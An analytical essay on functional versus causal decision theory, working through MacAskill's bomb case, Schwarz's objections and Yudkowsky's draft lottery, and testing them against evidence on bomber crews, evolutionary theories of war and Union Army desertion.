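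*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb in it. The post quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. Demski compares the agent to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational.

Neither comparison fits well, because the agent can still take the right box, whereas the passenger cannot get off the plane and the gambler cannot take back her stake. The agent is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that this flight will crash and boards it because flying is usually safe.

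A defender can point out that being willing to turn back at the gate doesn't make planes crash, whereas being willing to take the right box almost guarantees that the agent will find a bomb in the left one. That is a good reason to want to be someone who would take the left box. But the fact that the bomb is rare shows only that FDT's advice seldom does harm. To defend the advice when it does, a defender has to argue that we should judge the policy rather than the individual act.

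Demski argues for this on the grounds that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, so it also covers the cases in which she was right. Demski would judge the agent across all the cases, including those in which she was wrong.

MacAskill answered with an example in which someone expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but prefers the hummus after tasting both. MacAskill says that if we judge her choice by what she believed before tasting them, she should take the avocado. This objection fails because the best policy beforehand was to taste both and take whichever she liked better, and under that policy she should now take the hummus.

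His stronger objection is that a good procedure for making decisions need not be the standard for whether an act is right. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes measuring a theory by the results of enforcing it on a whole population of agents. A population that took the left box would do extremely well on a measure like this. CDT's defenders can accept this and still say that the rare member who sees a bomb should pay the $100.

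### Could she be the simulation?

MacAskill's description does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, then what the real agent would do on seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction. In that case, as one commenter explained, the real agent should take the left box if it is empty and the right box if the left one holds a bomb, which is also what UDT recommends. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* avoids this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast the agent's choice both with and without a bomb.

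If the simulated agent saw a bomb, anyone who sees one might be the simulation. If she is, taking the left box burns nobody and saves the real agent $100. Some defenders conclude that she should take the left box because she is almost certainly simulated.

Whether the agent can be almost certain that she is the simulation depends on what she is disposed to do. If she would take the left box, she can be, because the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does. If she would take the right box, both see a bomb, so she should think it equally likely that she is either. Taking the left box would then give her an even chance of saving the real agent $100 and an even chance of burning to death. The reply therefore reassures only agents who already intended to take the left box.

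In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) makes a related argument about Newcomb's Problem. He thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts. If the right pattern of thought is enough for consciousness, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was not real. CDT then recommends taking one box, for the same reason that it can recommend paying Omega. But in MacAskill's case, where the chooser would risk her life to save $100, a 50% chance that she is the simulation favours taking the right-hand box.

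Neal recommends taking both boxes when facing the less accurate predictors that people could actually build. He extends this reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where he thinks one should defect, and to large elections, where he thinks one should stay at home. Both conclusions depend on the usual assumptions, which leave out most people's real motives. These conclusions conflict with the comparisons Yudkowsky used to introduce his draft lottery.

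An agent may also care only about herself, whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, she will soon stop existing whatever she chooses, and if she is real, the left box will kill her. She should therefore take the right box. A commenter noted that UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", and so makes her treat her copies' interests as her own. He thought this acceptable for an artificial agent but a problem for people, who may well be selfish in this way.

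### When does a process count as a prediction?

MacAskill also argues that FDT depends on an unclear distinction between predictions and mere statistical patterns. In Newcomb's Problem, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT usually doesn't recommend taking one box, the answer that made it attractive.

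Next, MacAskill imagines a physical condition that makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT treats this as a statistical pattern and recommends taking both boxes. In a second version, someone examines people for the condition and fills the box for those who have it. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to call this a prediction and recommend taking one box, although the only change is that the causal chain now passes through a person. If the condition were gradually made more like a person making predictions, at some point a tiny change would reverse FDT's advice.

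*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that FDT recommends taking both boxes even when someone examines the condition, because the examiner's conclusion still doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. It gives the same answer for the predictor who relies on nationality. The 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* also bases its defence on whether the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. Vaniver notes that sudden reversals are common in sensible decisions. If a hotel's price rises a penny at a time, a traveller will at some point switch to another hotel.

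The hotel comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees or the agent is unsure whether it exists. Suppose she gives a probability of *u* to the possibility that the bomb's placement had nothing to do with her decision, in which case the left box holds a bomb half the time. Ignoring the predictor's tiny error rate, her expected losses before she looks are:

Take the left box if it holds a bomb: 0.5*u* × $10,000,000

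Take the right box if the left one holds a bomb: (1 − 0.5*u*) × $100

The left box is better only if *u* is below about 1 in 50,000. If she gives even a 1 in 1,000 chance to having misunderstood the predictor, her expected loss is about $5,000 from taking the left box and $100 from paying, so FDT recommends paying. In Newcomb's Problem, FDT recommends one box as long as there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the prediction depends on her decision. An FDT agent therefore needs only slight evidence of dependence to take one box, but must be almost certain of it to take the left box.

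This makes FDT's advice less alarming in practice, since nobody has ever had such good evidence about a predictor. It does not answer MacAskill's objection in the case he describes, where she has no doubts. It also does not give her a way to estimate *u*, which would require the missing account of subjunctive dependence.

### Schwarz's reluctant father

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He later published his objections. In one of his examples, a man can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer targets only people predicted to pay, and these predictions are extremely accurate. If ruin would cost the man $100,000, FDT recommends refusing whenever the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay, since it is too late to avoid being blackmailed.

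His more original example, Procreation, concerns a man deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would much rather have a miserable life than never have existed.

Let a miserable life be worth 6 to him, a childless life 10 and never existing 0. Suppose there is an even chance that his father's decision came from the same function as his own. Under FDT, he compares two outputs:

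Have a child: 6

Have no child: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

FDT therefore recommends having the child. But he already exists, and remaining childless would give him a life worth 10. CDT recommends that.

One commenter objected that the father cannot have faced the same choice, because the father's existence would then have depended on the grandfather's decision, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that the man only needs reason to believe that his father's choice was the same. Another commenter called the comparison unfair, because a son who follows CDT does not risk his own existence in the story. If each father used the same theory as his son, many of the sons who follow CDT would never have been born. That is a fair point about which theory does better overall, but this particular man still gains nothing by making himself miserable.

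Schwarz also doubts that an FDT agent can make sense of supposing that her decision function gives an output other than its actual one. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT had a different output, the box would be both empty and full, and it would contain a round square. Philosophers are still working on the problem. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Kocurek (2024) notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that they too lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

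Schwarz agrees that agents who resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins have an advantage, but he would create such agents by changing what they care about. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission refuses to pay, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone. Twins who care equally about each other both stay silent. A defender of FDT objected that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for reaching them. For soldiers, though, Schwarz's method could produce the same conduct as an updateless theory without requiring anyone to take the left box.

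### The wish to have been different

Defenders can still appeal to reflective consistency. Someone who pays the $100 may wish she had been the kind of person who would take the left box. A commenter on MacAskill's post argued that even a selfish person would commit to taking the left box before opening her eyes. Another replied that she had made no such commitment, and that taking the right box is now rational.

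How much the wish counts against the agent depends on her decision theory, as it did with Omega. An EDT agent would have committed herself at any time before she looked, but a CDT agent never had a reason to change if the predictor died before she was born. Even if paying makes the agent reflectively inconsistent, she loses only $100, whereas the hitchhiker's refusal to pay would have led to his death.

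Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that an ideally rational agent might need the ability to bind herself before the prediction in Newcomb's Problem. She will then take one box without deciding anything. A rational agent can therefore end up taking one box, but in Schwarz's view she cannot rationally decide to. Applied to Yudkowsky's lottery, this view would imply that soldiers could rationally rewrite themselves to fight, but that no rational theory could lead them to fight without the rewriting.

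He also doubts that agents should bind themselves against problems they have not yet heard of. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new one, so people who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. A commenter replied that people reward trustworthiness every day and that demons who punish it are rare. If so, a general policy of being trustworthy will usually benefit an agent, but this argument depends on how other people behave, so it doesn't apply to someone alone in the universe with a bomb.

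## Bomber crews, conscripts and deserters: what people do

Many soldiers have had to choose between running away and facing probable death, whereas nobody has met a predictor like the one who plants the bomb in MacAskill's example. Yudkowsky's claim about the draft concerns ideal agents. He also expected ordinary people to volunteer if a society of rationalists came under attack, and he had a backup plan in case they didn't.

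### A draw for one-way flights

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport told a story from the Second World War that closely resembles the draft lottery. He believed it was true but could not verify it. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's retelling, fliers at a bomber base in the Pacific had a 25% chance of surviving their quota of missions. Somebody calculated that a plane could carry twice as many bombs if it carried less fuel. Half as many flights would do the same work, but the planes would not have enough fuel to return. If the fliers drew lots, half would fly to certain death and half would live, so each man's chance of survival would double to 50%. Nobody put the plan into practice.

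Pinker thinks few people would accept such an offer, although it is fair and might save their lives. He takes this as a sign that people will risk death for a group only if they don't know when death will come.

In a single raid, one-way flights can kill fewer crews than ordinary ones. Suppose there are 40 targets, a plane normally carries ten bombs, and half the bombs hit. The raid takes eight ordinary flights, and if 75% of the planes fail to return, six crews die. If each plane instead carries twenty bombs and flies one way, the raid takes only four flights, so four of the eight crews survive instead of two.

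But the 25% in Rapoport's story is the chance of surviving a whole tour of missions. A one-way flight kills one crew and replaces two ordinary flights, so it saves lives only if the base loses more than half its planes on every ordinary mission. In each row of the table below, a crew has a 25% chance of surviving its tour, so on average 0.75 crews die for each crew that starts a tour of ordinary flights.

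| Missions in a tour | Losses per mission | Missions an average crew flies | One-way crews needed to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 37% | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 13% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 27 | 5% | 15 | 7.5 |

The draw saves lives only if a tour consists of a single mission. With two missions it makes no difference, and with more than two it increases deaths. If 5% of crews are lost on each mission, 100 crews would fly about 1,500 missions and 75 crews would die. Dropping as many bombs on one-way flights would take 750 crews, all of whom would die, so fliers in those conditions would have been right to reject the plan.

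Even at 75% losses, the calculation ignores the experience that returning crews gain, which probably makes them more accurate and harder to shoot down. It also ignores later raids, though the winners of one draw may have to enter the next. If the base replaces its losses and launches a second raid, a crew's chance of surviving both is 1 in 4 with draws and 1 in 16 without them. If the raids never stop, everybody eventually dies under either system.

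Suppose there is only one raid and the draw would double everyone's chances. A selfish flier should welcome it beforehand. If he loses, however, he has to compare certain death with the 25% chance of survival he would have had on an ordinary mission. The fact that the other losers reason as he does gives him no reason to fly, because they would all rather go back to the old system. He is in the same position as the selected soldier whose death is certain, and he would fly willingly only if he chose updatelessly. A flier who expects the losers to refuse has little reason to agree to the draw.

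Slight concern for the others would change this. At a base with 100 crews, 50 live if the losers all fly, compared with an expected 25 if they all refuse. If a loser thinks the other losers will do as he does, then by flying he gives up a 25% chance of living and raises the expected number of other crews that survive by 25.25. Treating each crew as one person, he should fly if he gives each of the others at least about a hundredth of the weight he gives himself.

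Nobody knows whether any fliers heard of the plan, so the story is not evidence of how they would have responded. Even if they had refused, one would need to know the losses per mission to judge whether they were irrational.

### When nobody knows who will die

Pinker's conclusion draws on an evolutionary theory of war. In *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations* (1988), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides try to explain why men have so often been eager to fight even though fighting kills many of them. The paper circulated for decades as a technical report before a journal published it in 2025, according to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Coalitional Psychology*.

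They consider a group of men who are certain to win an attack, will share the gains fairly and do not know which of them will die. The survivors get whatever the dead would have had. If access to women is what limits how many children the men have, deaths in the group need not reduce the average number of children per man. Natural selection depends on such averages, so it could favour joining the attack even if many of the attackers die. The argument doesn't apply to women, since a group of women would have fewer children in proportion to the number who died.

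Tooby and Cosmides give no equations, but a former student of theirs supplies a small model in *War. What is it good for?*. Two teams of 100 people pay $1 each to enter a game. Every player rolls a die with *N* sides, and anyone who rolls a one drops out. A coin toss then decides which team wins $1,000, which its remaining members share equally. The expected payoff for each player is

½ × (*N* − 1)/*N* × $1,000 / (100 × (*N* − 1)/*N*) = $5.

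The number of sides on the die does not change the expected payoff for a member of the winning team, because the larger share exactly offsets the greater risk of elimination. With a four-sided die, about 75 members remain and receive $13.33 each. With a hundred-sided die, about 99 remain and receive $10.10 each.

In the model, someone who dies loses only a share in the prize. This may be a fair way to count descendants, but someone who wants to live loses much more. The model could therefore explain why people feel eager for war without giving them a good reason to go.

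The result also holds only if everyone rolls. A player who secretly skips the four-sided die can expect about $6.64, while the others get slightly less than $5 each. A player who knows she will roll a one can expect only to lose her dollar. Tooby and Cosmides therefore think fighting groups depend on a "risk contract", under which members share the danger and the gains and punish anyone who hangs back.

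They predict that the willingness to fight will disappear when death becomes certain. A man who is sure to die gains nothing, in terms of descendants, by fighting on, except through what his death might do for his relatives. An army that makes death look certain to part of the opposing force should therefore make men panic and flee. It should also be easier to find men for a dangerous battle than for a one-way flight, even if the same proportion of the group dies in each.

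Selection favours whatever does best on average over many lives, much as an agent does when she ranks policies before a draw. It can still produce this pattern, because "fight unless you learn that you are doomed" does better on average than "fight even then", as long as nobody else responds to the difference. Fighting on after bad news does better only if companions can recognise those who would run and refuse to fight beside them, or can punish them afterwards.

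Researchers still disagree about how common war was during human evolution. Many documented hunter-gatherer societies fought wars, but some did not, and chimpanzees and bonobos behave very differently from each other. In *Evidence from Over 30 Studies*, Bartusevičius, Aminihajibashi and colleagues (2026) conclude from psychological experiments with about 12,000 participants that people have specialised mechanisms for noticing, counting and assessing hostile groups. This fits the hypothesis that small wars were a regular part of human evolution. But recognising an enemy is a different ability from staying to face one, so their results do not test the prediction about certain death.

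### Who deserted from the Union Army

Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Cowards and Heroes*, studied loyalty in the Union Army during the American Civil War, when deserting was fairly easy. An earlier version of the study (Costa and Kahn, 2001) reports that more than one in five of the white men who took part in the war died, over half of them from disease. Pay was low and often late. A deserter had only a 40% chance of being caught, and the army hardly ever executed those it arrested. Costa and Kahn conclude that a self-interested soldier would have deserted. More than 90% of Union soldiers did not, and half of those who completed a three-year term enlisted again.

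Their sample included 303 companies of roughly 100 men each. They recorded how many days passed before a soldier deserted, went absent without leave, was under arrest or became an officer. They then estimated how these times varied with four kinds of influence:

- The soldier's own circumstances, such as his age, occupation, family wealth and whether he was married.
- The make-up of his company, including how much the men differed in birthplace, occupation and age.
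- His commitment to the cause, which they judged from when he joined, whether he volunteered and how strongly his county had voted for Lincoln.
- Morale, for which they used Union victories and the proportion of his company who were dying.

Morale and commitment to the cause mattered, but the make-up of the company mattered more. Soldiers were less likely to shirk if the men in their company were similar in ethnicity, occupation and age.

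Costa and Kahn used a larger set of records for *Heroes and Cowards* (2008). According to Hamilton College, they analysed the lives of 41,000 Union soldiers (35,000 white and 6,000 black), and about 10% of the army deserted. The Los Angeles Times article *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war* reports that group loyalty mattered twice as much as ideology in preventing desertion.

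These men had strong reasons to stay that require no unusual decision theory. Companies usually came from one area, so a soldier served beside neighbours. Soldiers wrote home about who had been brave and who had not, and their letters travelled quickly and uncensored. A man who ran could expect his family and his town to hear of it. He might also stay because he cared about his friends in the company, though that concern is hard to separate from his wish for their respect.

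Men who resemble each other may also reason alike. If so, we would expect similar soldiers to stay together for the same reason as Ames and Bell, but we cannot distinguish this from friendship or shame using the records. A better test would use companies of similar strangers who could not report on each other at home. The Union soldiers were also not assigned to companies at random, so places that produced uniform companies may have differed from other places in unrecorded ways.

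Similarity can also help men desert together. Costa and Kahn cite Peter Bearman's finding that Confederate soldiers from North Carolina deserted more when they came from similar local backgrounds. Loyalty to their home area may have drawn them away from the army. Likewise, in the model of the draft, selected members who all reason alike may all fight or all flee.

Soldiers also responded to the prospects of victory. Union desertion reached a high point after the defeats of late 1862, and morale revived after the victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg the following July. Confederate desertion became an epidemic in 1865, when it was clear that the South could not win. This pattern fits Tooby and Cosmides's account, in which men join a fight when they think they will win. But it does not help us choose between decision theories, because under all of them a selfish soldier should leave a hopeless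 army if he can do so safely.

The reasons soldiers gave for continuing to fight varied from war to war. American soldiers in the Second World War mentioned finishing the task, solidarity with the group, thoughts of home, duty and self-respect. Ideology played only a small part. Yet American volunteers in the Spanish Civil War said ideology helped them most in overcoming fear in battle. The historian James McPherson found duty, honour and patriotism throughout the letters of American Civil War soldiers, along with loyalty to their units.

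The Union also conscripted men from March 1863, when too few were volunteering. A conscript could escape that round of the draft by hiring a substitute or paying $300, about a year's wages for an average worker. Over two million men served in the Union Army, at most 10% of them as conscripts or substitutes. Another 87,000 men paid the fee, which is at least about two for every five who served as conscripts or substitutes. Costa and Kahn call such payments rare, which is true relative to the whole army but less so relative to the men the draft brought in.

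This draft differed from the one Yudkowsky had in mind because the men had not all agreed to it in advance, and a rich man could escape it more easily than a poor one. Those who paid may have preferred peace to the war from the start, like Dora, or hoped that others would win it for them, like Edith. Their payments show how much many of them were willing to give up to avoid serving, but not which of these reasons they had.

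### Penalties agreed before the draw

Yudkowsky did not expect people to match his ideal agents. In *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, he points out that pure Prisoner's Dilemmas are extremely rare in real life, because people have reputations, care about each other to some degree and can arrange incentives. He therefore proposed first that a society of rationalists should encourage the belief that if soldiers all decide to run away, they are deciding that the barbarians will win, and should not teach its children that ideally rational people betray each other. He thought ordinary people would then volunteer, because readiness to defend one's community seems to be part of human nature.

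If too few people volunteered, the community could hold a lottery. If those selected would not obey, everyone could agree before the draw to give them drugs that increase courage and to shoot anyone who ran. Each person would accept these measures without knowing whether she would be selected, because they would give her the best chance of survival.

The same reasoning applies to orders. Yudkowsky thought a company of rational soldiers should use any method of deciding as a group that works better than obeying a captain. If they have no such method, they should obey the captain even when they privately disagree, and agree in advance to shoot, as a last resort, those who disobey. He added that soldiers need penalties less when they trust the way their group makes decisions. The Union Army gives this some support. Its discipline was weak, and men who had known their officers all their lives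 were slow to take orders from them. The men respected officers who looked after them and shared their dangers, and drove other officers to resign.

The more dangerous the fighting, the less the threat of being shot deters a selfish soldier from deserting. If the loss of one soldier hardly changes the result, and life after the war is worth the same to her either way, she should stay when her chance of surviving the fighting is greater than her chance of getting away. In the earlier model, a soldier survives with probability 0.1, so the army would have to catch more than 90% of deserters. In the Civil War, about four in five men survived. By this rough calculation, the Union Army's 40% chance of catching a deserter would have been high enough if it had regularly shot the men it caught. It didn't, so fear of execution cannot be the main reason most men stayed.

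The threat of punishment fails entirely when fighting means certain death, because a selfish soldier has nothing to lose by running. At worst she will be shot, and she may get away. Penalties that could keep an ordinary army from deserting could not have persuaded selfish fliers to board the one-way planes. Drugs might have done so, but they would have worked by altering the fliers' minds, which is a form of self-modification. When death is certain, then, Yudkowsky's fallback requires either self-modification or real concern for the people at home.

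Selfish CDT agents could agree to penalties even though they would not edit their own code in private. Suppose one member's vote decides whether the penalties will apply to everyone. On the earlier figures, with surrender worth 0.5, voting for the penalties is worth 0.91 to her and voting against them is worth 0.5, so she should vote for them if they will work. Once they are in force, fighting is also her best option if she is selected.

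Somebody also has to carry out the penalties. Tooby and Cosmides point out that punishing a deserter takes effort and involves danger, so people have a reason to leave it to others. The group would then have to punish those who would not punish, and so on. They suggest several ways out:

- People with more at stake, such as a leader with many relatives in the group, may gain enough from its success to enforce the rules themselves.
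- A threat costs little while nobody defies it. Someone with one bullet can control many unarmed people if her demands are mild enough that none of them wants to be the one she shoots.
- Those who want the rules enforced can threaten or persuade others to do the enforcing.

Tooby and Cosmides also consider expelling people who won't fight, which punishes the shirker but shrinks the group when it may need numbers. Groups under pressure should therefore prefer to force people to take part. Tooby and Cosmides expect feelings about shirking to be stronger in defence than in attack, because a successful defence benefits everybody, including those who stayed at home. Yudkowsky's rationalists are defending themselves, so they could probably count on strong disapproval of deserters before resorting to shooting them.

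### Is the sacrifice a second-tier rule?

His readiness to use penalties raised a question about the original claim. In an April 2009 LessWrong exchange on "two-tier rationalism", someone suggested that his advice to the rationalists sounded like a second-tier rule. At the first tier, a person judges each act by what it will achieve. At the second, she adopts a rule or habit because it works better overall than judging each act separately, even though it will sometimes require an act she would reject at the first tier.

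Yudkowsky replied, "Not exactly." He intended to work with self-modifying AIs, so he was interested only in theories that are reflectively consistent "and immediately so", which in his view excluded CDT and EDT as usually formulated. He did not mean the sacrifice of a soldier selected by the lottery to count as second-tier. The lottery had given her the best chance of survival if all other agents behaved as she did, and under the right theory she would choose to go when the time came.

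The word "immediately" rules out any theory that the agent would have to rewrite before the draw. This clarifies his claim but does not argue for it. Anyone who judges the sacrifice by the soldier's prospects after the draw will still regard it as a second-tier rule, whatever it is called.

Yudkowsky was more willing to apply the label to people. He wrote that if human beings cannot live up to "such stern rationality", they may have reason to use enforcement, which he called "second-tier-ish in a way". He thought one could still interpret enforcement as maximising, to the extent that people vote on it before the lottery.

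Yet by CDT's standards, agreed penalties hardly need a second tier. The voter chooses the penalties because they improve her prospects, and the selected soldier stays because the army will probably shoot her if she runs, so each act is best when it is performed. To a causal theorist, the ideal agent's act looks second-tier, because she walks to her death when nothing forces her. The enforced version is easier to defend, but it does not cover selfish people facing certain death, the case where the original claim is most striking.

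### Societies that are only moderately rational

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post feared that a society's fighting strength might fall before it recovered, and called this dip a "valley somewhere between barbarian and Bayesian". He expected that, all else being equal, a country with the values and rationality of twenty-first-century Harvard would lose to one with those of thirteenth-century Mongolia.

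People can enter the valley by learning only half of the argument about desertion. Suppose they used to stay at their posts because they believed in honour. Some of them then notice that a single desertion hardly affects the result, and they give up the belief without realising that their comrades are reasoning in the same way. They are right about the effect of one desertion, but together they make their community much less safe. In the earlier model, the chance of defeat rises from about 1% if five of the 100 selected soldiers desert to about 35% if 50 do.

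Another commenter thought such a valley plausible but far from obvious. He argued that more rational societies have better science and richer economies, and that a democracy can arm its working-class soldiers without the fear an aristocracy had of arming its peasants. He thought people who become slightly more rational may abandon customs that served them well, but those who become much more rational can see what those customs were good for and organise themselves to do better. He agreed that the benefits of greater rationality needed detailed evidence.

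Others questioned how far technology would help. One said that less developed societies can use inventions without paying to develop them, although history often seems to favour the inventors. Another observed that modern wars depend less on infantry and more on money and machines. That would make individual soldiers' willingness to fight matter less, but the problem would remain for any society that still needed some people to risk their lives.

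A little evidence from the Second World War counts against the simplest form of the worry, that learning to think for oneself makes people worse soldiers. Costa and Kahn cite studies of American soldiers in which better-educated men performed better in combat, as did older men and married men. But education is a poor measure of rationality, and these men served in the same army, under the same laws and with much the same ideas of duty. The commenter worried about what happens when a whole society begins to doubt those ideas, and a comparison between soldiers who mostly still shared them cannot settle that.
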